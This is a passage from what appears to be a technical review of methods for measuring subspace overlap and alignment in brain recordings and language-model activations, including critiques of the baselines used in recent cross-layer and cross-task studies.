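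The variance-accounted-for ratio, which appears in research on whether the brain holds different remembered items in separate subspaces, can avoid this problem. One version projects A's activations onto A's own subspace first and then onto B's, and divides the variance left after the second projection by the variance left after the first. For principal components, this equals

(λ₁a₁ + … + λₖaₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₖ).

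When A varies equally in every direction, this ratio equals the projection overlap instead of 1. Another version skips the first projection and divides A's variance within B's subspace by A's variance within its own subspace. That ratio can exceed 1 if A's subspace comes from a classifier or another method that doesn't maximize variance, because B's subspace may then capture more of A's variance than A's own does. Readers can't tell from the name alone which version a study used.

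### Positions in the human hippocampus

*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze* (Chericoni, Diao et al., 2026) applied the alignment index to 726 neurons from 21 epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. The patients used a joystick to chase prey on a screen, and in some sessions a predator chased them. The researchers mapped each neuron's average firing rate over 36 regions of the screen, separately for the positions of the patient's avatar ("self"), the prey the patient caught, the prey the patient ignored and the predator.

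The top ten components of the self maps explained 70.7 per cent of the variance in those maps, but only 9.6 to 12.6 per cent in the maps for the prey and the predator. The alignment index was 0.15 between self and the chosen prey, 0.12 between self and the unchosen prey, 0.17 between self and the predator, and 0.24 between self and the direction of the patient's gaze. All four were lower than expected from 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces drawn from the combined covariance of each pair (p < 0.001).

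Whether the index of 0.15 for self and the chosen prey exceeds chance depends on the null model. A uniformly random ten-dimensional subspace of the 726-dimensional space would give an index of about 0.02, so the two subspaces are much more aligned than this null model predicts. But each set of maps has only 36 regions and spans at most 35 dimensions after centring, so two sets span at most 70. Ten directions drawn evenly from those 70 dimensions would capture a seventh of the variance, which corresponds to an index of about 0.17, above the observed value. Uneven variance would tend to raise this chance level further.

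Sampling noise could also explain part of the low alignment. Chericoni and colleagues divided the trials into random halves 500 times and compared the covariance matrices. The self maps from the two halves resembled each other more than they resembled the chosen-prey maps in only 48 per cent of the splits. Noise this strong would give a low index even if the self and chosen-prey subspaces were identical. The evidence for a separate unchosen-prey subspace is stronger, because the self maps resembled each other more than they resembled the unchosen-prey maps in every split.

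The researchers also trained a classifier to tell left from right using activity related to the patient's own position, then tested it on the other maps. It was right 73 per cent of the time for the chosen prey and 32 per cent for the unchosen prey. Accuracy well below half means that the code for left and right was reversed for the unchosen prey. The alignment index can't detect such a reversal, because reflecting all the activations through their centre leaves their covariance unchanged.

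### Input and output alignment

The measures above compare two sets of activity. We can also ask whether a connection between two brain areas, or two layers, reads from the directions in which its input varies most. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, develop one alignment index for the connection's input and another for its output. Reduced-rank regression uses a weight matrix W of low rank r to predict an output area's activity from an input area's.

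Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the singular values of W, and let Σ_X be the covariance of the input activity, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. The variance that the connection passes on is Tr(W^T Σ_X W). Rotating W so that its strongest directions read from the input's largest components would give the maximum, s₁²λ₁ + … + sᵣ²λᵣ. Pairing them with the smallest components would give the minimum. The input alignment index is

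(actual − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

Suppose the input has variance 9 along one axis and 1 along another, and W reads from a single direction with strength 1. The index is 1 if W reads from the first axis, 0 if it reads from the second, and 0.5 if it reads from the diagonal between them.

A randomly oriented W can have an index near 0, so a low index doesn't show that the connection avoids the input's main directions. If one of 100 directions has variance 100 and the rest each have variance 1, a randomly oriented W of rank 1 passes on a variance of 1.99 on average, which gives an index of 0.01. The observed index should therefore be compared with the values for random rotations of W.

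The output alignment index needs a different definition because the variance arriving along any output direction can't exceed the total variance in that direction. Wu and Pillow multiply the arriving variance along each output component by that component's total variance and add the products. They then compare this sum with the largest and smallest values it could have for the same total arriving variance.

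For example, suppose the output components have variances of 6, 3 and 1, and the connection contributes 1, 2 and 0 of these. Weighting each contribution by its component's variance gives a sum of 1 × 6 + 2 × 3 = 12. The largest possible sum is 18, with all 3 units in the first component, and the smallest is 7, with 1 unit in the third component and 2 in the second. The output alignment index is therefore (12 − 7)/(18 − 7), or about 0.45. The communication fraction is the share of all output variance that comes through the connection, here 3/10.

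Wu and Pillow also show why using the weights alone can give the wrong subspace. In their example, W has two perpendicular directions, one twice as strong as the other, but the input varies nine times as much along the weaker one. The output variance from each direction is the input variance times the squared weight, so the weaker direction contributes 9 units and the stronger one 4. The best rank-1 approximation of W keeps the stronger direction, while reduced-rank regression keeps the weaker one, so the two results have a projection overlap of 0.

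### Attention heads weighted by data

The same problem affects comparisons between attention heads, since weight matrices don't show which directions the activations lie in. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into rank-one pieces. They note that weights reading only from directions perpendicular to an input's activations have no effect on that input.

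One paper uses a data-weighted Frobenius cosine similarity to compare the pieces that determine what information attention moves between tokens. The ordinary version treats each matrix as a long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists. The paper reports that the pieces that move information from the previous token use non-overlapping subspaces.

Weighting by activation variance can greatly change the measured overlap. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each read from 64 of 768 dimensions, sharing one direction but otherwise randomly oriented. Their unweighted projection overlap is 0.096, barely above the chance value of 0.083. If the shared direction holds 60 per cent of the activation variance and the rest is spread evenly across the other directions, then 95 per cent of the variance that the first head reads lies inside the second head's subspace.

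The weighted score also needs its own baseline. If the second head's subspace were uniformly random, its expected share of the variance would still be 64/768, or 0.083. But the standard deviation would be about eight times as large as for the unweighted overlap, because the score would depend mostly on one direction. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate the expected similarity between random matrices separately for the weighted and unweighted cases.

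### The share of the loss gradient in a concept subspace

A direction can also be weighted by how strongly the model's output depends on it. The gradient of a language model's loss (the error in its next-token predictions) with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the loss changes as each coordinate changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this gradient lies inside a concept subspace.

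Let U be an orthonormal basis of a k-dimensional concept subspace. For each of many activations, multiply the gradient g by its transpose to get the matrix gg^T, and let G be the average of these matrices. The share of the squared gradient length inside the subspace is

Tr(U^T G U) / Tr(G).

This share has the same form as the alignment index, with G in place of the covariance, but its denominator is the total instead of the most that k dimensions could capture. The expected share for a uniformly random subspace is k/d, however unevenly the gradient is spread. Wang and colleagues divide the share by k/d and take the base-2 logarithm. For part of speech they use 15 directions, or 1.5 per cent of Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions. If those directions contained 5.9 per cent of the squared gradient length, the score would be 2.

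A score of 0 only roughly marks chance level, because the logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms. If nearly all of the gradient lay along one direction, a random line would typically score about −1.1.

A more serious difficulty is that concept subspaces aren't uniformly random. Wang and colleagues obtain them from probes, which are fitted to the model's activations and may favour directions that affect the loss for reasons unrelated to the concept. They therefore train a second probe on the same inputs, with random labels assigned to each word type, and subtract its score from the first probe's. They call the difference Concept Energy.

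This subtraction makes a large difference. Training part-of-speech probes on between a quarter and a sixty-fourth of the data raised the peak score before subtraction to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its original value, although the probes fitted less well. The peak Concept Energy stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its original value.

They tracked 12 concepts, including part of speech, named entities and word frequency, through 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia models. From step 64 onwards, Concept Energy was positive in 90 per cent of the combinations of concept, layer and checkpoint in Pythia-1B and 87 per cent in Pythia-410M, up from 59 and 55 per cent in the first 32 steps.

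The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest improvement in probe performance for 9 of the 12 concepts in the larger model and 11 in the smaller. When Wang and colleagues instead used the step at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, that step preceded the improvement for only 4 concepts in each model.

The result was less sensitive to rank. For part of speech in Pythia-410M, the Concept Energy curves at ranks 4, 8 and 12 closely followed the curve at rank 15, with median rank correlations of at least 0.93. Wang and colleagues caution that Concept Energy describes the geometry of the gradient and isn't evidence that the model uses a concept.

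### When weighting helps and when it hides a concept

Weighting by variance helps when the chosen rank is too high. In the earlier example of two contexts that share only two directions, the projection overlap falls to 0.04 at rank 50. If the shared directions have variance 10 each and the 48 private ones 0.01 each, the alignment index is 20/20.48, or 0.98, because the private directions hold almost no variance. For the same reason, Elsayed and colleagues could safely use ten components even though two of them held about 70 per cent of the preparatory variance.

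Weighting does harm when the concept itself has little variance. Suppose two contexts have these variances:

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 60 | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| Context B | 60 | 39 | 0 | 1 |

If topic and sentence position account for the first two axes, and the concept uses e₃ in context A and e₄ in context B, then the two contexts represent the concept in perpendicular directions. The alignment index at rank 3 is still 0.99 both ways. The projection overlap of 0.67 is also misleading, but it does show that one of the three directions differs.

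Computing the covariance from label averages instead of individual activations solves this problem. Averaging over many prompts with the same label removes most of the variation from topic and position, if these are balanced across labels. In the example, only e₃ remains in context A and only e₄ in context B, so the index is 0. Elsayed and colleagues similarly averaged over repeated reaches and subtracted the mean across all reach directions at each moment, so their index describes only the activity that differs between reach directions.

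Label averages can still hide a weak contrast within a concept. If one contrast between the days of the week, such as weekday against weekend, has 50 times the variance of the others, the index mostly measures that contrast. Listing all the principal angles, with the variance along each principal vector, shows whether the weaker contrasts changed.

Variance alone also doesn't determine how much a direction affects the model's output. In Wu and Pillow's formula, a direction's effect is its variance times the square of how strongly the next stage reads it. A direction with 1 per cent of the variance has more effect than one with 60 per cent if the next stage reads it eight times as strongly, because 1 × 64 is greater than 60 × 1. An alignment index based on activation variance would give almost no weight to the first direction, while a score weighted by the loss gradient could give it most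 of the weight.

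## Evidence on sharing across layers in language models

Overlap between two layers is hard to interpret because the residual stream carries each layer's output forward unless later layers change it. If a concept subspace at layer 8 reappears at layer 20, the layers in between may have used and renewed it, or they may not have changed it. Most published cross-layer comparisons lack a baseline that accounts for this.

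### Earlier studies

Hernandez and Andreas (2021) found that linguistic features tend to occupy fewer dimensions in the early layers of ELMo and BERT. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, report a similar trend in Llama-3.1 70B, where the number of components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance rises sharply in the middle layers. Their count covers all variation between prompts, not just the variation due to one feature.

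Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) found that in XLM-R, a multilingual model, the directions separating the average activations of different languages stay relatively stable through the middle layers. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of subspace and found a stable block of middle layers in Gemma 2 2B.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2023) measured angles between probe subspaces to track nine language tasks through pretraining. The subspaces emerged and shared information during an early critical phase, then specialised. Later Concept Energy measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that probes can lag behind the loss gradient during training.

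### What the residual connection produces on its own

The activation at layer m is the activation at an earlier layer ℓ plus the updates from the layers in between. If those updates are the same on average for two classes, the difference between the class averages is the same at both layers, and the overlap between the layers is 1 even if no later layer uses the concept.

Overlap also falls slowly when the updates do depend on the class but point in unrelated directions. Suppose every layer adds a vector of the same length to the class difference, perpendicular to all earlier ones. The squared length after ℓ layers is then proportional to ℓ, and the squared cosine between layers ℓ and m is ℓ/m. For layers four apart, this gives:

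| Layers | Squared cosine |
|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 14 | 0.71 |
| 20 and 24 | 0.83 |
| 40 and 44 | 0.91 |
| 70 and 74 | 0.95 |

In this example, late layers look much more alike than early ones even though every layer does the same thing. If each update is instead 0.3 times as long as the current class difference, the squared cosine for layers four apart is 0.71 at any depth. The expected overlap therefore depends on the size of the updates, which researchers can measure.

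Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found that layer updates are nearly orthogonal to the residual stream throughout eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) had already argued that a residual block's output typically stays close to its input instead of replacing it. One of its arguments is that if every layer computed new features, removing a layer from a trained network would completely change the next layer's input.

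The residual connection also makes it meaningful to compare directions between layers. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) compared multilayer perceptrons with and without residual connections, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ignores rotations, and the cosine between an input's activations at two layers. Without residual connections, CKA could be high when the cosine was not. With them, CKA followed each layer's accuracy, and the paper concludes that the connections remove the ambiguity about rotation.

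Uniformly random subspaces are therefore too weak a null model for nearby layers. A better one keeps the earlier layer's concept and randomises only what later layers add:

1. Compute the matrix of label averages at layer ℓ, and the amount each later layer adds to it.
2. Apply a separate random rotation of activation space to each addition. This preserves its size and the arrangement of the labels but not its direction.
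3. Add the rotated matrices to the one from layer ℓ, estimate the subspace at layer m and compute its overlap with layer ℓ.
4. Repeat many times.

An observed overlap above this range means later layers write into the existing subspace more than chance predicts, while one below it means they move the concept elsewhere. If most of the variance in the updates lies in a few directions, drawing the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the updates gives a stricter test.

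An untrained network with the same architecture also controls for residual connections, which make activations at successive layers dependent even before training. The untrained GPT-2 that Xiao and colleagues tested matched the uniform formula only because they compared the weights of separate heads, which start out as independent random numbers.

### Four recent studies and their controls

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measure angles between layers. The fourth is by Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*.

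| Study | Subspace | Rank | Score | Random control for the angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | span of frequently active autoencoder latents | varies by layer | median angle | 100 other latents per layer |
| Xu and colleagues | principal components of activations | 95% of variance at each layer | projection overlap | none reported |
| Lombardo and colleagues | directions that a trained lens corrects most | 1 to 50% of d, the same at every layer | mean cosine | none reported |
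| Jiang and colleagues | principal components of pooled activations | 95% of final-layer variance, the same at every layer | geodesic distance | none reported |

None of the four includes a split-half ceiling or a residual-stream null in its main comparison. Only Xu and colleagues add a second estimator.

### Frequently active directions in Gemma 2 2B

Most latents (dictionary entries) of a sparse autoencoder are active on few tokens. Sun and colleagues studied the exceptions, called dense latents, using an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. At each layer, they took the subspace spanned by latents active on more than 20 per cent of tokens. They then computed the principal angles between the subspaces for every pair of layers and reported the median.

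The median angles are low among layers 0 to 4 and among layers 10 to 22, while the last few layers have large angles with all earlier ones. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent of tokens gives the same three groups, with less similarity overall. As a control, Sun and colleagues drew 100 random non-dense latents at each layer and found median angles near 90 degrees for all pairs of layers.

The control compares 100 latents drawn at random from each layer, so it would give large angles even if every ordinary latent persisted. If each of the 16,384 latents at one layer had an exact counterpart at the next, the two draws would contain 100 × 100/16,384, or about 0.6, matching pairs on average. The dense subspaces don't have this problem because they include every latent above the threshold. The control therefore can't show that dense directions persist more than ordinary ones.

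The control subspaces may also differ in rank from the dense ones, but this matters less. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the median angle between uniformly random subspaces is about 80 degrees at rank 100 and 86 degrees at rank 20, a small gap compared with the difference between low and near-perpendicular angles.

A more serious problem is that the measured rank of the dense subspaces may be too high. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents tend to come in antipodal pairs, which point in nearly opposite directions and so describe one line. If the two directions are not exactly opposite, they span a plane whose second dimension reflects only the small mismatch between them. An algorithm that keeps every dimension above rounding error gives this mismatch the same weight as the line. If all latents were paired, half of the dimensions would be mismatches, and the median angle would fall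 on the boundary between the meaningful half and the rest. Dropping directions with small singular values would avoid this.

Sun and colleagues provide good evidence that the dense subspace belongs to the model and isn't an artefact of autoencoder training. They deleted it from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on the result, which learned far fewer dense latents. Deleting the span of an equal number of non-dense latents didn't have this effect. The experiment doesn't measure how accurately one autoencoder recovers the subspace. Comparing two autoencoders trained on separate data at the same layer would measure this and give a ceiling for the overlap between layers.

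Evidence that doesn't rely on angles also supports the late change. At layer 25, the final layer, about 20 per cent of dense latents promote or suppress tokens that start with a particular letter, and latents of this kind are dense only at that layer. Another 40 per cent lie largely in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts, and some of these latents regulate how confident the prediction is.

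Some directions could still persist through the whole model despite the three groups. Latents that track a token's position in the context appear at all depths, and a pair of latents consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component. One or two shared directions barely change the median angle, so detecting them would require the smallest angles. The persistence of the first component also suggests a stricter null that draws random subspaces from each layer's activation covariance.

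### A conceptual subspace in Llama-3.1 70B

Xu and colleagues gave models a reverse-dictionary task. Each prompt contained up to 48 descriptions paired with words, such as "dried grape" with "raisin", followed by a new description and an arrow. Llama-3.1 70B produced the right word for 88 per cent of descriptions after 24 examples. The researchers recorded the activations at the arrow for object concepts drawn from a database of 1,854. They centred the activations at each layer, kept the principal components that explained 95 per cent of the variance and computed the projection overlap between layers.

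Overlap between layers is low up to about layers 36 to 40 and consistently high after that. Xu and colleagues interpret this as the formation of a shared subspace in which later layers operate. Five smaller models also have high overlap in their later layers, although it starts relatively later in the Qwen2.5 models.

The comparison is stronger because the researchers centred the activations and averaged over five runs with different examples in the prompts. But the rank rises at the same depth as the overlap, and a higher rank raises the overlap expected by chance. At rank 1,000 in the model's 8,192 dimensions, the chance overlap is 0.12. Repeating the comparison at one fixed rank would separate this effect from a change in the directions.

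The residual connection could also produce part of the pattern. Every prompt ends with the same arrow, so the embedding at that position is identical for all concepts, and all variation between concepts comes from the layers' updates. This matches the example above where the squared cosine is ℓ/m. In that example, overlap is low among early layers and high among late ones without any special subspace. The change is gradual, however, so a sharp rise near layer 38 would be evidence of something beyond the residual connection.

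Sampling noise could raise the overlap further. Each layer's subspace is estimated from fewer than 2,000 activations in 8,192 dimensions, and all layers use the same prompts, so the estimates share some of their error.

### What generalised canonical correlation adds

Principal angles can't detect a concept that later layers have copied into different directions. Canonical correlation analysis can, as in the example of a weekday circle that reappears in a perpendicular plane. The generalised version (GCCA) compares many layers at once. Let X_ℓ be the matrix of centred activations at layer ℓ, with a row for each of n concepts and a column for each of d coordinates. GCCA finds one matrix G with r orthonormal columns, together with a d-by-r matrix W_ℓ for each layer, that minimise

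Σ ‖G − X_ℓ W_ℓ‖_F².

Each W_ℓ specifies how to recover the shared values in G from layer ℓ. For the copied weekday circle, G would hold each day's two coordinates on the circle. W₈ would recover them from the first plane, and W₂₀ from the second.

Xu and colleagues applied GCCA to layers 38 to 79 of Llama-3.1 70B. The correlations between the layers' readings were close to 1, but the spans of the W_ℓ matrices changed gradually, with the spans of adjacent layers more similar than those of distant ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that later layers preserve a common structure while refining the subspace that holds it.

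The near-perfect correlations are weak evidence for this conclusion because the database has only 1,854 concepts, while all six models have at least 2,048 dimensions. If the rows of X_ℓ are linearly independent before centring, then for any centred G, some W_ℓ satisfies X_ℓ W_ℓ = G exactly. Two layers would then align perfectly even if they were unrelated or their concepts had been shuffled. Xu and colleagues add a ridge of 0.01 to the fit, which prevents an exact match but changes little if the activations vary much more than that.

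The pairwise similarities of concepts were also nearly identical across layers. This isn't independent evidence, because the similarities come from X_ℓ W_ℓ, and if these products all approximate the same G, their pairwise similarities must be similar too.

The ranks also suggest that the number of concepts affects the result. Xu and colleagues chose the rank r by shuffling the concepts separately within each layer 500 times and counting the eigenvalues above the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues. The table lists the median rank over five runs and the overlap expected between uniformly random subspaces of that rank.

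| Model | Dimensions | Layers used | GCCA rank | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 8,192 | 38–79 | 1,180 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 16–31 | 1,250 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 16–31 | 1,245 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 50–63 | 1,221 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 22–28 | 1,292 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 32–36 | 1,537 | 0.75 |

Five of the six ranks lie between 1,180 and 1,292, although the models' dimensions range from 3,584 to 8,192. We would expect this if the size of the dataset, which is the same for every model, largely determined the rank. Xu and colleagues report that alignment weakened when they set r to 2,048, which they attribute to less consistently shared directions. But a matrix with at most 1,854 rows can't have 2,048 orthonormal columns, so the limit may come from the data and not the model.

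A fairer test would fit G and the W_ℓ matrices on some concepts and measure the correlations on others. The correlations should stay high if the layers share structure and fall to about 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers ran GCCA only on the layers that the SVD had already identified as similar, so it partly checks the SVD result but can't confirm where the shared region begins.

The intervention results are stronger, and they include a comparison with random subspaces of the same rank. Xu and colleagues corrupted the examples in the prompt and then restored only the part of the activation inside the GCCA subspace. Near layer 40, this recovered 91 per cent of the lost log-probability of the correct word when they corrupted the descriptions, and 88 per cent when they corrupted the words. When they replaced the new description, recovery peaked at 98 per cent near layer 42 and was still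 82 per cent at layer 78. Random subspaces recovered far less, but in Qwen2.5 3B, where the GCCA subspace takes up three-quarters of the activation space, they often did as well or better.

These experiments show that each layer's subspace contains information the model uses, but not that one subspace works for all layers, because every layer had its own W_ℓ. Restoring activations at layer 60 with the subspace from layer 40 would test whether one subspace works for both layers.

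### Two surveys across many models

Lombardo and colleagues studied the information a model uses to predict the next token. For each layer ℓ, they trained a lens that changes the activation h to (I + A_ℓ)h + b_ℓ so that the model's final readout gives the right prediction early. Each layer's subspace is the span of the top k right singular vectors of A_ℓ. In eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the mean cosine between the subspaces of consecutive layers rises, stays nearly level and then falls. On average, these phases take up 20, 59 and 21 per cent of the layers.

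The fixed rank is a strength of this design, because a change in similarity with depth can't come from a change in rank. The boundaries also moved little when k varied from 1 to 50 per cent of the dimensions. The absolute values are harder to interpret without a baseline, since uniformly random subspaces of these sizes already have substantial mean cosines:

| k as a share of d | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
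|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine by chance | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The fall in overlap in the last phase may be partly sampling noise. A_ℓ measures how much the lens has to correct the activation, which is less near the output. If A_ℓ is small, noise from training could determine its leading singular vectors, and consecutive layers would look different even if the model stored its predictions in the same subspace. Lombardo and colleagues found similar losses on training and validation text, but this doesn't test whether the lens's directions are stable. Training two lenses per layer on separate text and comparing their subspaces would measure the highest overlap that this noise allows.

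The residual connection could also explain the three phases. Updates grow by up to ten times in the last phase, and larger updates rotate a subspace more. Comparing the similarity curve with the curve predicted from update sizes alone would show how much of the pattern the update sizes don't explain.

Jiang and colleagues covered 31 models and 30 text tasks. For each model and task, they pooled the token activations of each text into one vector. They set the rank to the number of components that explain 95 per cent of the final layer's variance, and used that rank at every layer. The geodesic distance between consecutive layers averaged about 12 for models trained to produce text embeddings and about 8 for six general language models.

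These averages can't be compared directly if the models have different ranks. A distance of 12 corresponds to a typical angle of 69 degrees at rank 100 but 34 degrees at rank 400. The same problem affects Jiang and colleagues' finding that the distance between the first and last layers predicts how well an embedding model performs. The rank correlation between this distance and benchmark scores averages 0.64 and is significant for 28 of 30 tasks. But a model with a higher-rank final layer can also reach a larger distance. They cite earlier work that uses the effective rank of embeddings to predict performance. Dividing the distance by the square root of the rank would remove most of this effect.

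They also tested whether layers that barely move the subspace are dispensable. They ranked layers by how much the subspace moved and turned, then skipped those with the least change. Skipping 5 per cent of the eligible layers reduced benchmark scores by 2.1 per cent on average, compared with 4.8 per cent for random layers, but skipping 20 per cent reduced them by 21 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for random layers. A layer that barely moves the subspace may therefore still be needed, because it can change the activations within the subspace.

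### Separating persistence from recomputation

A concept persists if an early layer writes it to the residual stream and later layers leave it there. It is recomputed if a later layer writes it again. Either process can give an overlap of 1 between layers, but a concept deleted at layer 8 can return only if a later layer recomputes it.

One way to tell whether a concept persisted or was removed and rewritten is to run the model normally, estimate the subspace U at layer 8, and project each later layer's contribution to the label averages onto U. If these projections are close to zero, the concept persisted. If one layer removes the weekday circle and another writes it back into the same plane, their projections are large and opposite. Comparing only layers 8 and 20 would miss this because the two changes cancel.

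A second test is to delete the subspace at layer 8, run the model on to layer 20 and estimate the concept again there. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) uses a related method in protein language models. It cancels one layer's update by setting its output equal to its input, then tracks how the change spreads through later layers. For models that process tokens from left to right, it cancels the update only at earlier token positions and measures the effect at later ones, which isolates what attention passes between tokens.

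If the concept returns after deletion, the model can rebuild it but may not normally do so. BERT's gender information remained readable after researchers deleted a subspace that identified gender almost perfectly, so a later layer could restore the concept from another copy that it would otherwise ignore. The projections from the run without deletion show whether later layers normally write to the subspace. If they don't, and the concept still returns after deletion, the model has a backup copy, and the original overlap between layers comes from the concept persisting from earlier layers.

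## Evidence on sharing across tasks, domains and languages

The residual stream can carry a subspace from one layer to the next, which creates overlap between layers, but it can't carry one between two contexts compared at the same layer. Their subspaces can still overlap because both contexts pass through the same weights, their activations vary most in the same few directions, and researchers often write the prompts for both from one template.

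### Four tasks that use addition

Feucht and colleagues compared four tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. In three of them, the model has to name the month, weekday or hour that comes a given number of steps after another. The fourth is ordinary addition of numbers up to 100. They ran distributed alignment search (DAS) separately on each task. DAS looks for a subspace where swapping the contents between prompts changes the answer as predicted. Each run used 3,584 pairs of prompts to search for one variable at the last token, either the starting concept, the offset or the answer.

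At layer 18, the best rank for the answer subspace was 8 for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and addition. Swapping the contents of these subspaces between prompts in new pairs gave the predicted answer in 85 per cent of cases for months and 94 to 98 per cent for the other tasks.

Feucht and colleagues measured the overlap between different tasks' subspaces as the mean cosine of the principal angles and compared it with the overlap of 1,000 pairs of random rank-16 subspaces. The overlap between answer subspaces rises around layers 16 to 20 and is far above that of the random pairs. The subspaces for the starting concept and the offset also overlap well above chance just before the computation at layer 18.

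The choice of rank can't explain this result, because uniformly random subspaces of these ranks have an expected mean cosine of at most about 0.06.

The estimator could explain part of the overlap, because DAS started its search inside the principal components that hold at least 90 per cent of each task's variance. If two tasks' activations vary mostly in the same directions, the searches start in overlapping subspaces. The overlap in early layers gives a rough estimate of this effect, because the last token doesn't yet hold the answer there, so there is nothing for DAS to find. Random subspaces drawn from the same principal components at each layer would be a cleaner baseline.

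Noise in the estimated subspaces would normally lower their overlap, so it could explain why the tasks don't overlap more. Repeating distributed alignment search (DAS) on one task with different prompts and initializations would show the highest overlap to expect given this noise.

The neurons that write to these subspaces are further evidence of sharing. For each neuron in the multilayer perceptron at layer 18, the researchers took the vector it adds to the residual stream and measured the fraction of its length that remains after projection onto a task's answer subspace. For a random direction, this fraction would be about 0.04 to 0.06. With a threshold of 0.4, they found 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. The 28 addition neurons include every neuron on the other lists except one for hours. Setting these 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition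 from 95 to 24 per cent.

### Patching between tasks

Two subspaces can have small principal angles even if the model uses their contents differently. Cross-task patching tests whether the model uses both in the same way by copying part of an activation from a prompt in one task to a prompt in another. Feucht and colleagues combined the answer subspaces of the two tasks into a joint subspace, with up to 24 dimensions for months and addition, and replaced the part of the activation inside it.

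If the model uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months, copying activations from "6+8=" into any of these questions should make it answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. At layer 18, this worked about as often as the model answers questions about months correctly without intervention. On each of the three calendar and clock tasks, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time.

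In the other direction, copying from a months question into an addition prompt made the model output the sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. The model never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September but produced different numbers, so the subspace holds the sum before it wraps around the year. When the model answered the months question wrongly, patching still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases.

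A successful patch means that the source activation carries the sum along directions the model uses for the target task. If the model stored the sums for months questions only in directions perpendicular to those, patching would transfer no useful information. Patching a DAS subspace can activate normally dormant pathways, which can make the subspace look meaningful when it isn't. This is unlikely to explain the result here because DAS was never trained to transfer between tasks.

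However, patching inside the joint subspace doesn't prove that the two DAS subspaces coincide. On a months question, the model could represent the sum twice, once in the subspace that DAS found for months and once in the directions it uses for addition. Patching only along the closest pairs of principal vectors would show whether the part the two subspaces share is enough to produce the effect.

### The same subspace or the same geometry

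Principal angles depend only on the two subspaces, not on how the activations are arranged inside them. Suppose context A places the four seasons at the corners of a square in a plane, in calendar order. Three other contexts differ from A in different ways:

| Context | Overlap with A | Same distances between seasons | Accuracy of a classifier from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: the same square in a perpendicular plane | 0 | yes | chance |
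| C: the same plane, with summer and autumn exchanged | 1 | no | 2 of 4 |
| D: the same plane, with the square turned by 90 degrees | 1 | yes | 0 of 4 |

The classifier assigns each point to the nearest season in context A. In context B, every season projects to the centre of A's plane, so the classifier can't distinguish them. In context D, it labels each season as the neighbouring one.

Principal angles test whether the subspaces are the same. Comparing the distances between labels tests whether the labels have the same geometry, even if the subspaces differ. Transferring a classifier or patching activations tests both, and also whether each label has the same position.

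Weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B resemble context D. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from weekday questions into addition prompts, the model's answers were consistently 4 higher than expected with Monday as 1. Patching in the opposite direction also required counting Monday as 5. Anyone who assumed Monday was 1 would have seen the patch fail and might have concluded that weekdays and numbers use different subspaces. Steering, however, worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, and the researchers don't claim to understand how the model numbers weekdays.

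Feucht and colleagues also found evidence of shared geometry. They trained probes only on addition to read the sine and cosine of the sum for periods such as 2, 5 and 10. When they applied these probes to the other tasks at layer 18, the activations formed circles with the same periods, even though months, weekdays and hours repeat every 12, 7 and 24 steps.

### Other comparisons between contexts

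*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) compares domains such as places and organisms. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compares three modes of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Among the studies from earlier sections, Nadaf compares subject areas, Sharma and colleagues compare categories of refused request, and *Beyond Language* compares ways of writing the same piece of reasoning.

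| Study | Models | Subspace | Rank | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | DAS | 8 to 16 | 0.002 to 0.004 |
| Sakata and colleagues | four, 3 to 14 billion parameters | inputs that most affect a map from child to parent concept | 128 to 256 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Jain and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | PCA of differences from a neutral prompt | angles listed by component | k/3,584 |
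| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B | SVD of reckless minus cautious activations | 4 | 0.0008 |
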